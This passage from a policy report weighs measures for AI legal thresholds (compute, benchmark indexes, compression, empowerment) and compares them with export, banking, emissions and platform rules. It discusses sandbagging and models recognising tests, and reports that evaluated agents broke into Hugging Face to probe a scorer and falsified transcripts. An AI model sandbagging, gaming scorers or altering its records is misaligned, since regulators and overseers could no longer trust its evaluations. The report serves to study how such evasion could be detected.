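The rule suits compression particularly well. Anyone who encodes a text in fewer bits and recovers it exactly has shown that the better score is possible, provided the model had not already seen the text. A higher empowerment score is weaker evidence because the estimate can be too high, as it was for the small models that invented invalid commands.

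### Measures without an answer key

A measure without an answer key has no answers to leak or memorise, so its score is harder to inflate. But a developer trying to avoid legal duties wants to lower the score, and a regulator will find that harder to detect without an answer key.

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing should still get some answers right by chance. One that does much worse must know the right answers to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small models told to do badly. The check did not expose them, because they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. It would also miss a model that deliberately underperforms but stays above chance, for example by scoring 38% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Even this check can't be used for empowerment, because no outcome counts as correct.

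The most successful remedy for sandbagging is to train the model on one correct answer, so the regulator must have one. For compression, the regulator can use any similar text, since the text itself shows what the model should have predicted, but it is unclear what a correct answer would be for empowerment. Taylor and colleagues used only tests with clear answers, and they suggest that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

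An agent may also try to influence the scorer that any measure needs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. These agents were trying to pass, but an agent that can alter its records could also make itself look weaker. Effective empowerment would be especially vulnerable to this, because its estimate comes entirely from such records.

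Developers have so far had little reason to game task-free measures, since no law uses them and few customers look at them. The measures therefore appear resistant to gaming partly because they haven't been tested. Researchers could repeat Taylor and colleagues' experiment with one team trying to lower a model's empowerment or compression score without reducing its success on hidden tasks, and another trying to recover the original score. The testers in the first experiment spent 240 hours on five models, so it would be practical for a regulator to run such a trial for each measure before writing any into law.

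## Whether others could reproduce and audit the result

Two honest testers can get different scores for the same model. If one score is above the threshold and the other below it, the developer and the regulator will each rely on the score that suits them, and a court may have to choose between them. A trigger therefore needs a measure that others can reproduce, and outsiders need enough access to the model to try reproducing the result.

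### Why honest testers disagree

Results vary for four main reasons. Most models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Another set of questions on the same subject would be a little easier or harder. A different test harness may give the model more memory, more time or a better prompt. Finally, two laboratories may interpret the same written instructions differently or disagree about doubtful answers.

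Repeating a test in one laboratory reduces the variation between runs but not the variation between laboratories. Suppose a model's index on Hobbhahn and colleagues' four tests typically varies by 0.03 between runs in one laboratory, and its long-run average typically varies by 0.08 between laboratories. Independent errors add as squares, so a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory has a typical error of √(0.03² + 0.08²), or 0.085. Averaging a hundred runs in that laboratory would reduce the error only to about 0.08. A developer that calculates its margin of error from its own repeated runs will therefore make the margin far too small.

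### The error from 198 questions

If a test's questions are a random sample of all the questions it might have asked, the standard error of a score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA-diamond, the test of hard science questions, has 198. For a model that gets about half of them right, the error is √(0.25 / 198), or 3.6 percentage points. The index multiplies the GPQA-diamond score by 3.27, so the error in the index is 0.12.

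The choice of test questions can be enough to change how the law treats a model. Hobbhahn and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.11, 0.12 above their threshold of 0.99. With a different set of 198 similar questions, the model would fall below the threshold about one time in six.

The other three tests add little to the error. HumanEval has 164 problems and contributes about 0.05. MMLU-Pro and MATH-level-5 each have more than a thousand questions and contribute less. The total error for a model like Mistral Large is about 0.13. A regulator that wanted a steadier index would start by lengthening GPQA-diamond. Halving that test's error would require four times as many questions, or 792, and each one takes an expert a good deal of work to write.

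### When fixed questions remove the error

This error matters only if the score is meant to describe more than the questions asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the U.S. standards agency, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them.

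Suppose a model always gets 40% of the GPQA-diamond questions right, always gets another 40% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its expected score is 50%. The table shows the standard error in percentage points.

| | One run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues ask for three runs on this test. Three runs reduce the test's contribution to the index's error to about 0.03 if the law names the 198 questions. But extra runs hardly help if the law is about scientific ability in general, because they provide no information about questions outside the test.

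A legislature can define its trigger as the score on a named set of questions. Every tester then uses the same set, so the legal dispute no longer involves sampling error. But NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, so sampling error may still lead the law to treat two models differently when there is no good evidence that one is more capable.

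Fixed questions also leak, and a developer can train a model to fail them. New or secret questions remedy both problems but bring back the sampling error. A regulator therefore has to give up some reproducibility to make gaming harder.

Giving the new questions to the reference model too can recover part of the loss, since a hard set lowers both scores. How much this helps depends on how often the two models find the same questions hard. If both score about 50% and their results on individual questions correlate at 0.8, the gap between their scores has an error of 2.2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the error is 3.6 points, the same as for a single score.

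NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as item response theory does. On data from 22 frontier models, it often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages. But the model relies on more assumptions, and a developer just above the threshold could challenge any of them in court.

A regulator can use the same analysis to decide whether to add more runs or more questions. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent across runs than on the argument task, but their results varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help most on the table task, and adding runs would help most on the argument task.

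### What happens when every answer must be right

The best models of late 2026 still vary between runs, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four, and only details such as names or layout differ within a family.

The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of four prompts as passed only if a model answered each prompt correctly four times. The same five models averaged 86% by that standard.

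Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 99% chance of being right each time would get 16 answers in a row right only 85% of the time. For the same reason, the stricter standard magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right.

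Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The results don't show that an average over hundreds of questions is unstable, but they do show that a law has to state which number it uses, because the same set of answers can yield 97% or 86%.

A third measure, the chance of at least one success in several tries, may be more relevant to misuse because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Each of the top 11 models solved at least one prompt in every family when given 16 tries, so this measure did not separate them.

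### Settings, graders and laboratories

A laboratory that runs the right questions can still get a misleading score by choosing the wrong settings. Many models let the user choose how long they reason. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families fell by at least 18 points, from 92.4%, when they switched it from very high effort to low. The older GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points, from 83.4%, so it scored higher than the newer model at low effort. A threshold of 78% would have covered only the older model if the laboratory had tested both at low effort.

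Refusals and length limits also affect scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, although the questions were harmless. This lowered its score on whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%, because one refusal fails the family. DeepSeek-R1 ranked low in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table because it ran out of room before answering. A refusal may make a product less useful, but it is not evidence that the model lacks an ability.

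Graders were a smaller source of error. Kelly and colleagues had one AI model mark the answers and another review those marked wrong, and the second model flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. A law that relied on an AI grader would still have to specify its version, or scores could change when the developer updated the grader.

The model under test must also remain available. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A regulator could repeat a test a year later only if the developer had kept the original model.

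Governments have begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes that began in November 2024, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran its first joint test that month, on Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2026, the network published guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

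Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers the same way but may vary how they obtain them. A prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do. Evaluators who want to know a model's limits may therefore adjust their prompts for each model, provided they record every change and its effect.

This is sensible for research but awkward for a legal trigger. If two laboratories search for the best prompt, the one that searches harder will get the higher score. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the two ARC-AGI-3 setups show how large the difference can be. A regulator could limit the search to a fixed budget, or let any tester submit a better method and accept the highest score that others can repeat. The second rule covers more models over time, but developers can't be certain that their models will stay below the threshold.

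The network's guidance also does not cover tests of agents, which raise further questions about tools and software. Effective empowerment and ARC-AGI-3 are both tests of agents, so the guidance covers existing benchmarks better than it covers two of the three families of task-free measures.

### How repeatable the task-free measures are

Compression is the most repeatable of these measures. The model assigns probabilities to a given text and picks no words at random, so two laboratories using the same model, text and settings should get almost exactly the same number, with small differences from how their chips round numbers. The choice of text adds sampling error, but text is plentiful enough to keep that error small. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 bits per character across documents, the average over 7,000 documents would have a standard error of about 0.002, a tenth of the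 gap between the leading Gemma and Qwen models in Tan and colleagues' test.

Effective empowerment has a source of error that the other measures lack, because its estimator is a set of trained neural networks. Song and colleagues note that imperfect training can leave some bias, so two auditors who trained their own estimators on the same records could get different scores.

A regulator could avoid this by publishing one trained estimator for everyone to use. But an estimator trained on the records of today's agents might score next year's agents inaccurately, and retraining it would change the scale. Either way, the regulator would have to test how much the score varies between estimators trained from different random starts.

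Measures of learning efficiency vary mainly with the choice of games. A model tends to either understand an ARC-AGI-3 game or fail to, so its score on one game is often close to 0% or 100%. For a model that averages 50% over 55 hidden games, the sampling error could be as much as √(0.25 / 55), or 6.7 points. Running the test five times would cost about $130,000 at the price of GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard harness.

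### Guard bands

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard way to handle results close to a legal limit is to set a guard band, a margin between the limit and the result that leads to action. In England and Wales, for example, the drink-driving limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but the police have traditionally prosecuted only from 40.

The width of the band depends on the measurement error and on how often the regulator is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of a mistake in one direction, the band is 1.645 times the standard error, or 0.21 for an index with a standard error of 0.13.

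The regulator must also decide whether to cover models that measure too close to the threshold to classify reliably. If it covers only models with a measured index above 1.20, it will wrongly cover a model exactly at the threshold 5% of the time, and weaker models less often. If it covers every model that measures above 0.78, it will rarely miss one whose true index is above the threshold. Four of the 33 models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table lie between these values, including GPT-4o, the reference model.

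A guard band reduces one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other, without improving the measurement. Under the rule that favours developers, a model with a true index of 1.20, well above the threshold, would be missed half the time.

A better measurement narrows the uncertain band. If the law fixed the questions and the remaining error were 0.04, the band would run from about 0.92 to 1.06, and only GPT-4o and Mistral Large would be in it. A regulator could also give every model a short test and give the long one only to models inside the band.

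Training compute needs a guard band too, because the European guidelines allow estimates to be off by 30%. To be sure of catching every model above the threshold, the Commission would have to examine all models reported at 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more. This margin is small, since training compute differs between models by factors of ten or more. On a logarithmic scale, the margin is about 15% of the distance between the European and American thresholds.

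### What an outsider needs to check each measure

To audit training compute, an outsider needs the model's design, the number of training tokens, and records of which chips ran and for how long. The auditor can then calculate compute from the design and token count, and compare the result with the chip records. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on H100 chips and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at about 35% of their top speed, which is normal. If Meta had claimed only 10²⁵ FLOP, the implied speed would have been 9% of the maximum, and an auditor would have questioned the claim.

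Such a check requires little more than an accountant's time, but an auditor can compare only the records it receives. A developer could leave out a training run, or describe it as an experiment on another model. Bills from a cloud company make this harder because the developer does not control them. A developer with its own data centres has no such bills, but the auditor could ask for electricity records instead. If chips run at 35% of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about eight million chip-hours and uses roughly eight million kilowatt-hours.

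Checking a benchmark index costs up to $6,000 and requires only the ability to send the model questions and read its answers. The main risk is that the developer could recognise the auditor's account and send the auditor's questions to a weaker version of the model, or to the same version with less time to reason. An auditor can guard against this by repeating the test through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results. Epoch AI makes a related comparison between the GPQA-diamond scores developers report and those from its own runs.

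To measure compression, an auditor needs the base model's probability for every token, but customers often cannot use the base model. With those probabilities, the calculation costs less than a dollar. A developer could report distorted probabilities, but an auditor who can also sample the model's output can check them. If the model picks a word 80% of the time and the developer reports 72%, a few hundred samples will usually reveal the difference. Sampling doesn't help if the developer has handed over a different base model from the one behind its product.

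To check an empowerment score, an auditor needs the behaviour records, the environment that produced them and the trained estimator. With the records alone, the auditor can repeat the calculation but can't tell whether the records are complete or true. It would be safer for the auditor to run the environment on its own computers and keep its own record of what the agent did.

The access needed to audit learning efficiency depends on the kind of learning being measured. To measure learning within a session, the auditor needs to send questions and let the model keep its memory between moves. The hidden tasks then pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them for later training. To measure learning by fine-tuning, the auditor needs permission to train the model, or a copy of its weights. Fine-tuning access is also the best available defence against sandbagging,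 so regulators have reason to ask for it whichever capability measure they use.

With any of these measures, the auditor has to know that the model it tested is the one the developer sells. One solution is a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from all of a model's parameters, which changes if anyone alters even one of them. The developer would register the fingerprint before testing, and an inspector could later check that the model on the developer's servers has the same one.

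Publishing a model's weights makes most of these checks much easier, because anyone can then run the benchmarks, measure compression or fine-tune the model. But an outsider who counts the parameters for the compute formula still can't tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used in training, which the formula also requires.

### What evaluators get to see

Access to commercial models depends largely on what the developer agrees to. METR had access to GPT-5's written reasoning, for example, but researchers who test models through the ordinary paid service see much less. Kelly and colleagues reported how many tokens each model used for reasoning, but they warn that companies count these differently. Many services also leave out the token probabilities that an auditor would need to check a compression score.

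Illinois will be the first U.S. state to require outside audits. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), adds that the bill sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting.

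The audits might not measure capability. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls them compliance audits, and an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework without calculating any capability scores.

The audits also come too late to verify the trigger. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls "material modifications" to an earlier model. A company that reports 0.9 × 10²⁶ falls outside the law, so it does not have to hire an auditor, even if the true figure is higher. To catch under-reporting, a regulator needs the power to inspect companies that say they are below the threshold. Spot checks would be enough, since few companies can afford a training run of that size.

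It is also unclear who would audit the result. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. Financial auditors know how to examine chip records and bills, but few can tell whether an agent's low score reflects its ability or a badly written prompt. Auditors are therefore likely to be ready for a compute trigger sooner than for any measure of capability.

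At the federal level, outside audits are voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a four-point accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as centred on independent audits and internal controls. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety".

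By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should meet by then to review compliance. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

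These auditors could become useful for a future trigger even if they measure nothing at first. Once a company has given an outsider access to its models and records, having that outsider run a standard test on each new model adds little work. But if six auditors each chose their own test, nobody could compare their results. Someone would first have to publish the questions or texts, the settings and the method of calculating the error.

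### The five measures compared

The table applies the seven tests for a legal trigger to each measure. The costs are for one measurement of one model and leave out the work of designing the test.

| | Training compute | Benchmark index | Effective empowerment | Compression | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Loosely, and less well as algorithms improve | Better than compute, until the tests saturate | Unknown for frontier systems | Well across model sizes, poorly among similar models | Partly, because it can miss skills a model already has |
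| When the value is known | Before training | After training | After training | During pre-training | After training |
| Cost | An accountant's time | Up to $6,000 | About $5,000 to $32,000 | Less than $1 | $26,098 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Main reason results differ | Which operations count | Choice of questions, and settings | Environment, prompt and estimator | Choice of text | Harness, and choice of games |
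| What an outsider needs | Chip records and bills | Ability to question the model | Behaviour records, environment and estimator | Token probabilities from the base model | Ability to question or fine-tune the model |
| Cheap way to lower the result | Distil a stronger model | Answer some questions wrongly | Do little during the test | Report less confident predictions | Take unnecessary actions |
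| What an update requires | A new number | New tests and a new threshold | New environments, and perhaps a new estimator | New text and another run of the reference model | New games and new human baselines |

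## What threshold rules in other fields show

Regulators of computers, banks, cars and online platforms have long based legal duties on numerical measures. No company has yet had a legal reason to lower its score on a task-free measure, so these older rules are the best available evidence of what companies would do if they had such a reason.

### Export limits on computers and chips

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's specifications, not by running programs on it. MTOPS was therefore task-free in much the same sense as some measures of AI capability, and it had a similar weakness. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in 1998 that MTOPS described a machine's raw speed, which could differ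 from its performance on a given application.

In January 1996, the US limit for exporting computers without a licence to a group of countries that included Russia was 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. The next year, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence.

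As chips improved, the limits rose 27-fold over six years, doubling about every 15 months. The civilian limit was 28,000 by August 2000, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that the President raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials set the export limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001. The law also required them to consider every military use of the computers they were about to release. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had found 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers above the previous civilian limit of 20,000. The President's report to Congress covered only 22. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the auditors concluded that the 2002 increases "were not adequately justified"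 either. Officials had come to base the limit on market availability instead of danger, and an AI regulator could do the same by raising a capability threshold whenever models above it became common.

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking weaker computers into a cluster. GAO found that clusters built from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. A law that tests AI models one at a time has the same gap, because a customer can have many copies of a model work together.

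Buyers could also get around the limit by choosing a computer below it and adding processors later. GAO suggested rating each computer by the highest speed its owner could upgrade it to, but the agencies never examined this option. The equivalent for AI would be to rate a model by the most it can do after fine-tuning and with good tools.

MTOPS was also a poor way to compare individual machines, because it depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved to and from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance differed from the MTOPS rating by up to a factor of two. By 2000, government experts and the industry agreed that the measure was outdated and invalid, but it was not replaced until after a December 2005 agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

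The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in the United States:

APP = Σ W × R

R is a processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The weights were meant to bring the measure closer to useful performance, but the limit still had to rise as computers improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), for example, raised it.

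In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of chips used to train AI. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, and it exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

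Nvidia then designed the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but has a 400-gigabyte-per-second connection, and the H800, a similar version of its faster H100. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could reduce the connection speed and leave the computing speed alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) concluded that some chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training AI as those it covered. It also rewrote the performance formula, because companies had pointed out that it could be calculated in several ways.

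CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed criterion and added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said this would cover the A800 and H800.

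The Bureau of Industry and Security intended the density condition to "preempt future workarounds". A designer might replace a chip that scores 4,800 with two that score 2,400 each. If each new chip measures 400 square millimetres, its density is 6 and it still needs a full licence. If each measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 3, but the designer must pay for twice as much silicon, and the seller must still notify the government before exporting the chips to China.

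Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400 and had a low density, so it avoided even the notification requirement. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a great deal when a model is answering questions, and in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it. Each version of the rule measured only some of the features that made a chip useful, and Nvidia kept its chips strong in the others. A developer could respond to a capability index the same way, by limiting the abilities it tests and selling a model that is strong in others.

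### Bank size and bank capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, the U.S. Congress chose a simpler measure for banks, their total assets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. In *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (2018), Bouwman, Hu and Johnson found that banks just below this threshold, and just below another at $10 billion, responded by growing more slowly. These banks avoided the added requirements by actually staying smaller, so their avoidance did little to weaken the law.

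The largest international banks must hold extra capital according to their size and activity. Regulators have mostly measured these at the end of the year, so a bank can lower its requirement by cutting back temporarily. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that these banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, and that banks with more to gain cut back more. In 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI regulator could similarly test models on unannounced dates, through ordinary customer accounts.

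In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply such rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was between the two new thresholds, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers, but also the lighter rules and less assertive supervision that followed the 2018 law. The bank had passed $100 billion in 2021, yet its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

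Total assets were also a poor measure of the bank's risk. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and its long-term bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. A larger bank without these problems would have been safer. Raising the threshold may have left more of the risky banks outside the rule, but even the old threshold would have treated this bank the same as a sound one of the same size.

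Bank capital rules offer a closer comparison between simple and detailed measures. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses. There are two main ways to measure whether a bank has enough:

Leverage ratio = K / ΣA

Risk-weighted ratio = K / Σ(w × A)

Under a risk-weighted requirement, a bank's capital must be at least a set percentage of its assets, with the value of each asset multiplied by a risk weight that is lower for safer assets. A leverage requirement applies a percentage to the same assets without the weights. Suppose government bonds have a weight of 0 and business loans a weight of 1. One bank has $80 billion in bonds and $20 billion in loans, and another has $100 billion in loans. Under a risk-weighted requirement of 8%, the first needs $1.6 billion in capital and the second needs $8 billion. Under a leverage requirement of 3%, each needs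 $3 billion.

Large banks may use their own models to calculate many of the risk weights that help determine how much capital they need. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012) that this system had become far too complicated, with several million calculations for a large bank. In their sample of about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, helped predict before the 2008 financial crisis which banks would fail, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. Behn, Haselmann and Vig later found, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), that German banks systematically underreported risk when their own models determined how much capital they needed.

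Critics reply that simple rules reward hidden risk. The first bank in the example needs $3 billion in capital under the leverage rule whatever it owns. It could therefore exchange $17.5 billion of its bonds for business loans without needing more capital, because 8% of $37.5 billion is also $3 billion. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2020) found that banks constrained by a new U.S. leverage requirement moved into riskier securities with higher returns, but it did not find that the banks became riskier overall.

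Haldane and Madouros's evidence has another limitation. Before the crisis, most countries outside North America had no leverage requirement, so many of the banks in the sample had reason to manipulate their risk-weighted ratio but not their leverage ratio. The comparison was therefore partly between a measure that banks were already targeting and one that they could ignore. Findings that compression is harder to inflate than benchmark scores have the same limitation, because AI developers already target benchmark scores and have had less reason to target compression.

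International rules now require banks to meet both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted capital ratio. A bank that underreports its risks still has to satisfy the leverage ratio, and one that keeps adding risky assets will eventually reach the risk-weighted limit. Using two measures gives this protection only if the same trick doesn't work on both. In AI, a model that recognises tests could underperform on both a benchmark index and a test of learning efficiency.

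### Volkswagen and on-road testing

European regulators used to measure a new car's emissions only on rollers in a laboratory, while a driver followed a fixed 20-minute pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern made results easy to reproduce, but it also helped software recognise the test. In September 2015, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched an official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the U.S. limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

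Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed it. In 2014, the researchers reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year before it admitted what the software did.

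Contag and colleagues later examined about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating device in more than 400 (*How They Did It*, 2017). They could read the exact conditions the software used to detect a test. An AI model that recognises tests has no such list of conditions in its code, and it may behave differently during tests without anyone having told it to.

Carmakers also improved their results without breaking the law, for example by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. Developers have similar freedom when they choose the prompts and settings for an AI test.

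In 2017, Europe introduced a longer and more varied laboratory test and added a road test. In the road test, a car carries measuring instruments through 90 to 120 minutes of urban, rural and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and hills make every trip different, so software can't recognise the test from a fixed pattern, but the results also vary more. The rules allow for this variation by multiplying the legal limit by a "conformity factor". The nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, so the initial factor of 2.1 allowed 168 on the road, and a later factor of 1.43 allowed 114.

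Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In 2018, the EU's General Court agreed that the European Commission had in effect raised the limit, which it had no power to do. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022, ruling that the cities were not entitled to sue, so it did not settle whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. An AI regulator that adds a guard band to a threshold could face the same objection, since a wide enough margin amounts to a different threshold.

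Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to record the fuel they use in everyday driving. In the Commission's first results, published in 2024, petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than in the laboratory, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. Records of ordinary use can therefore reveal errors that remain after regulators improve the test. AI developers hold comparable records of how customers use their models, but these contain private conversations, so a regulator could not collect them as freely as fuel readings.

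### Counting users under European platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Six platforms have challenged their designations in court, even though counting people seems easier than measuring capability. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that the law sets no single method of counting. A person who sees content on a platform is a user, even without buying or clicking on anything. The minimum time someone must stay to be counted can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service.

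The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and those of outside sellers, and only the second business counts as a platform. More than 83 million people a month used its site. Zalando claimed that only about 30 million counted, an estimate based on the value of outside sellers' sales. But for some products its pages looked the same whoever the seller was, so Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen an outside seller's offer. *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that the Commission could therefore count all 83 million.

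The ruling puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which is best placed to collect better data. Garot adds that the court saw little harm in overestimates, because what matters under the law is whether a platform is above the threshold, not by how much. This is reasonable for a platform that would be above the threshold under any method, but Zalando's own estimate was well below it. Zalando also complained of unequal treatment. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its chief executive said that the Commission had counted Zalando's visitors but other companies' users. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status* that Pornhub's operator likewise told the court that the Commission had relied on flawed data.

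Zalando waited more than two years for a judgment on its April 2023 designation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* records its appeal in November 2025. An AI model would probably be obsolete before a case of this length ended.

The Commission lost a related case about the counting method. It charges the largest platforms a yearly fee that depends on their number of users, and it set out the counting method in its individual decisions on Meta's and TikTok's fees. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act. A change to the AI Act's compute threshold would also belong in a delegated act. The Commission has appealed the ruling. If the same reasoning applied to a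 capability trigger, a regulator could not leave the prompts, test harness and scoring rules to an informal guide, because they can change a score as much as the counting method changes a user count.

A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, covers services that are important gateways between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a service is such a gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can rebut this presumption, as a developer can under the AI Act, but De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* describes the standard of evidence as high.

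Some companies have met the standard. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission agreed not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, although all four exceeded the thresholds. Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* describes rebuttal as a two-step process with a different standard at each step. The company must first raise serious enough doubts, and the Commission then investigates. How serious the doubts must be is in dispute. *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, told the Court of Justice in May 2026 that it had only to call its status into question, not to disprove it.

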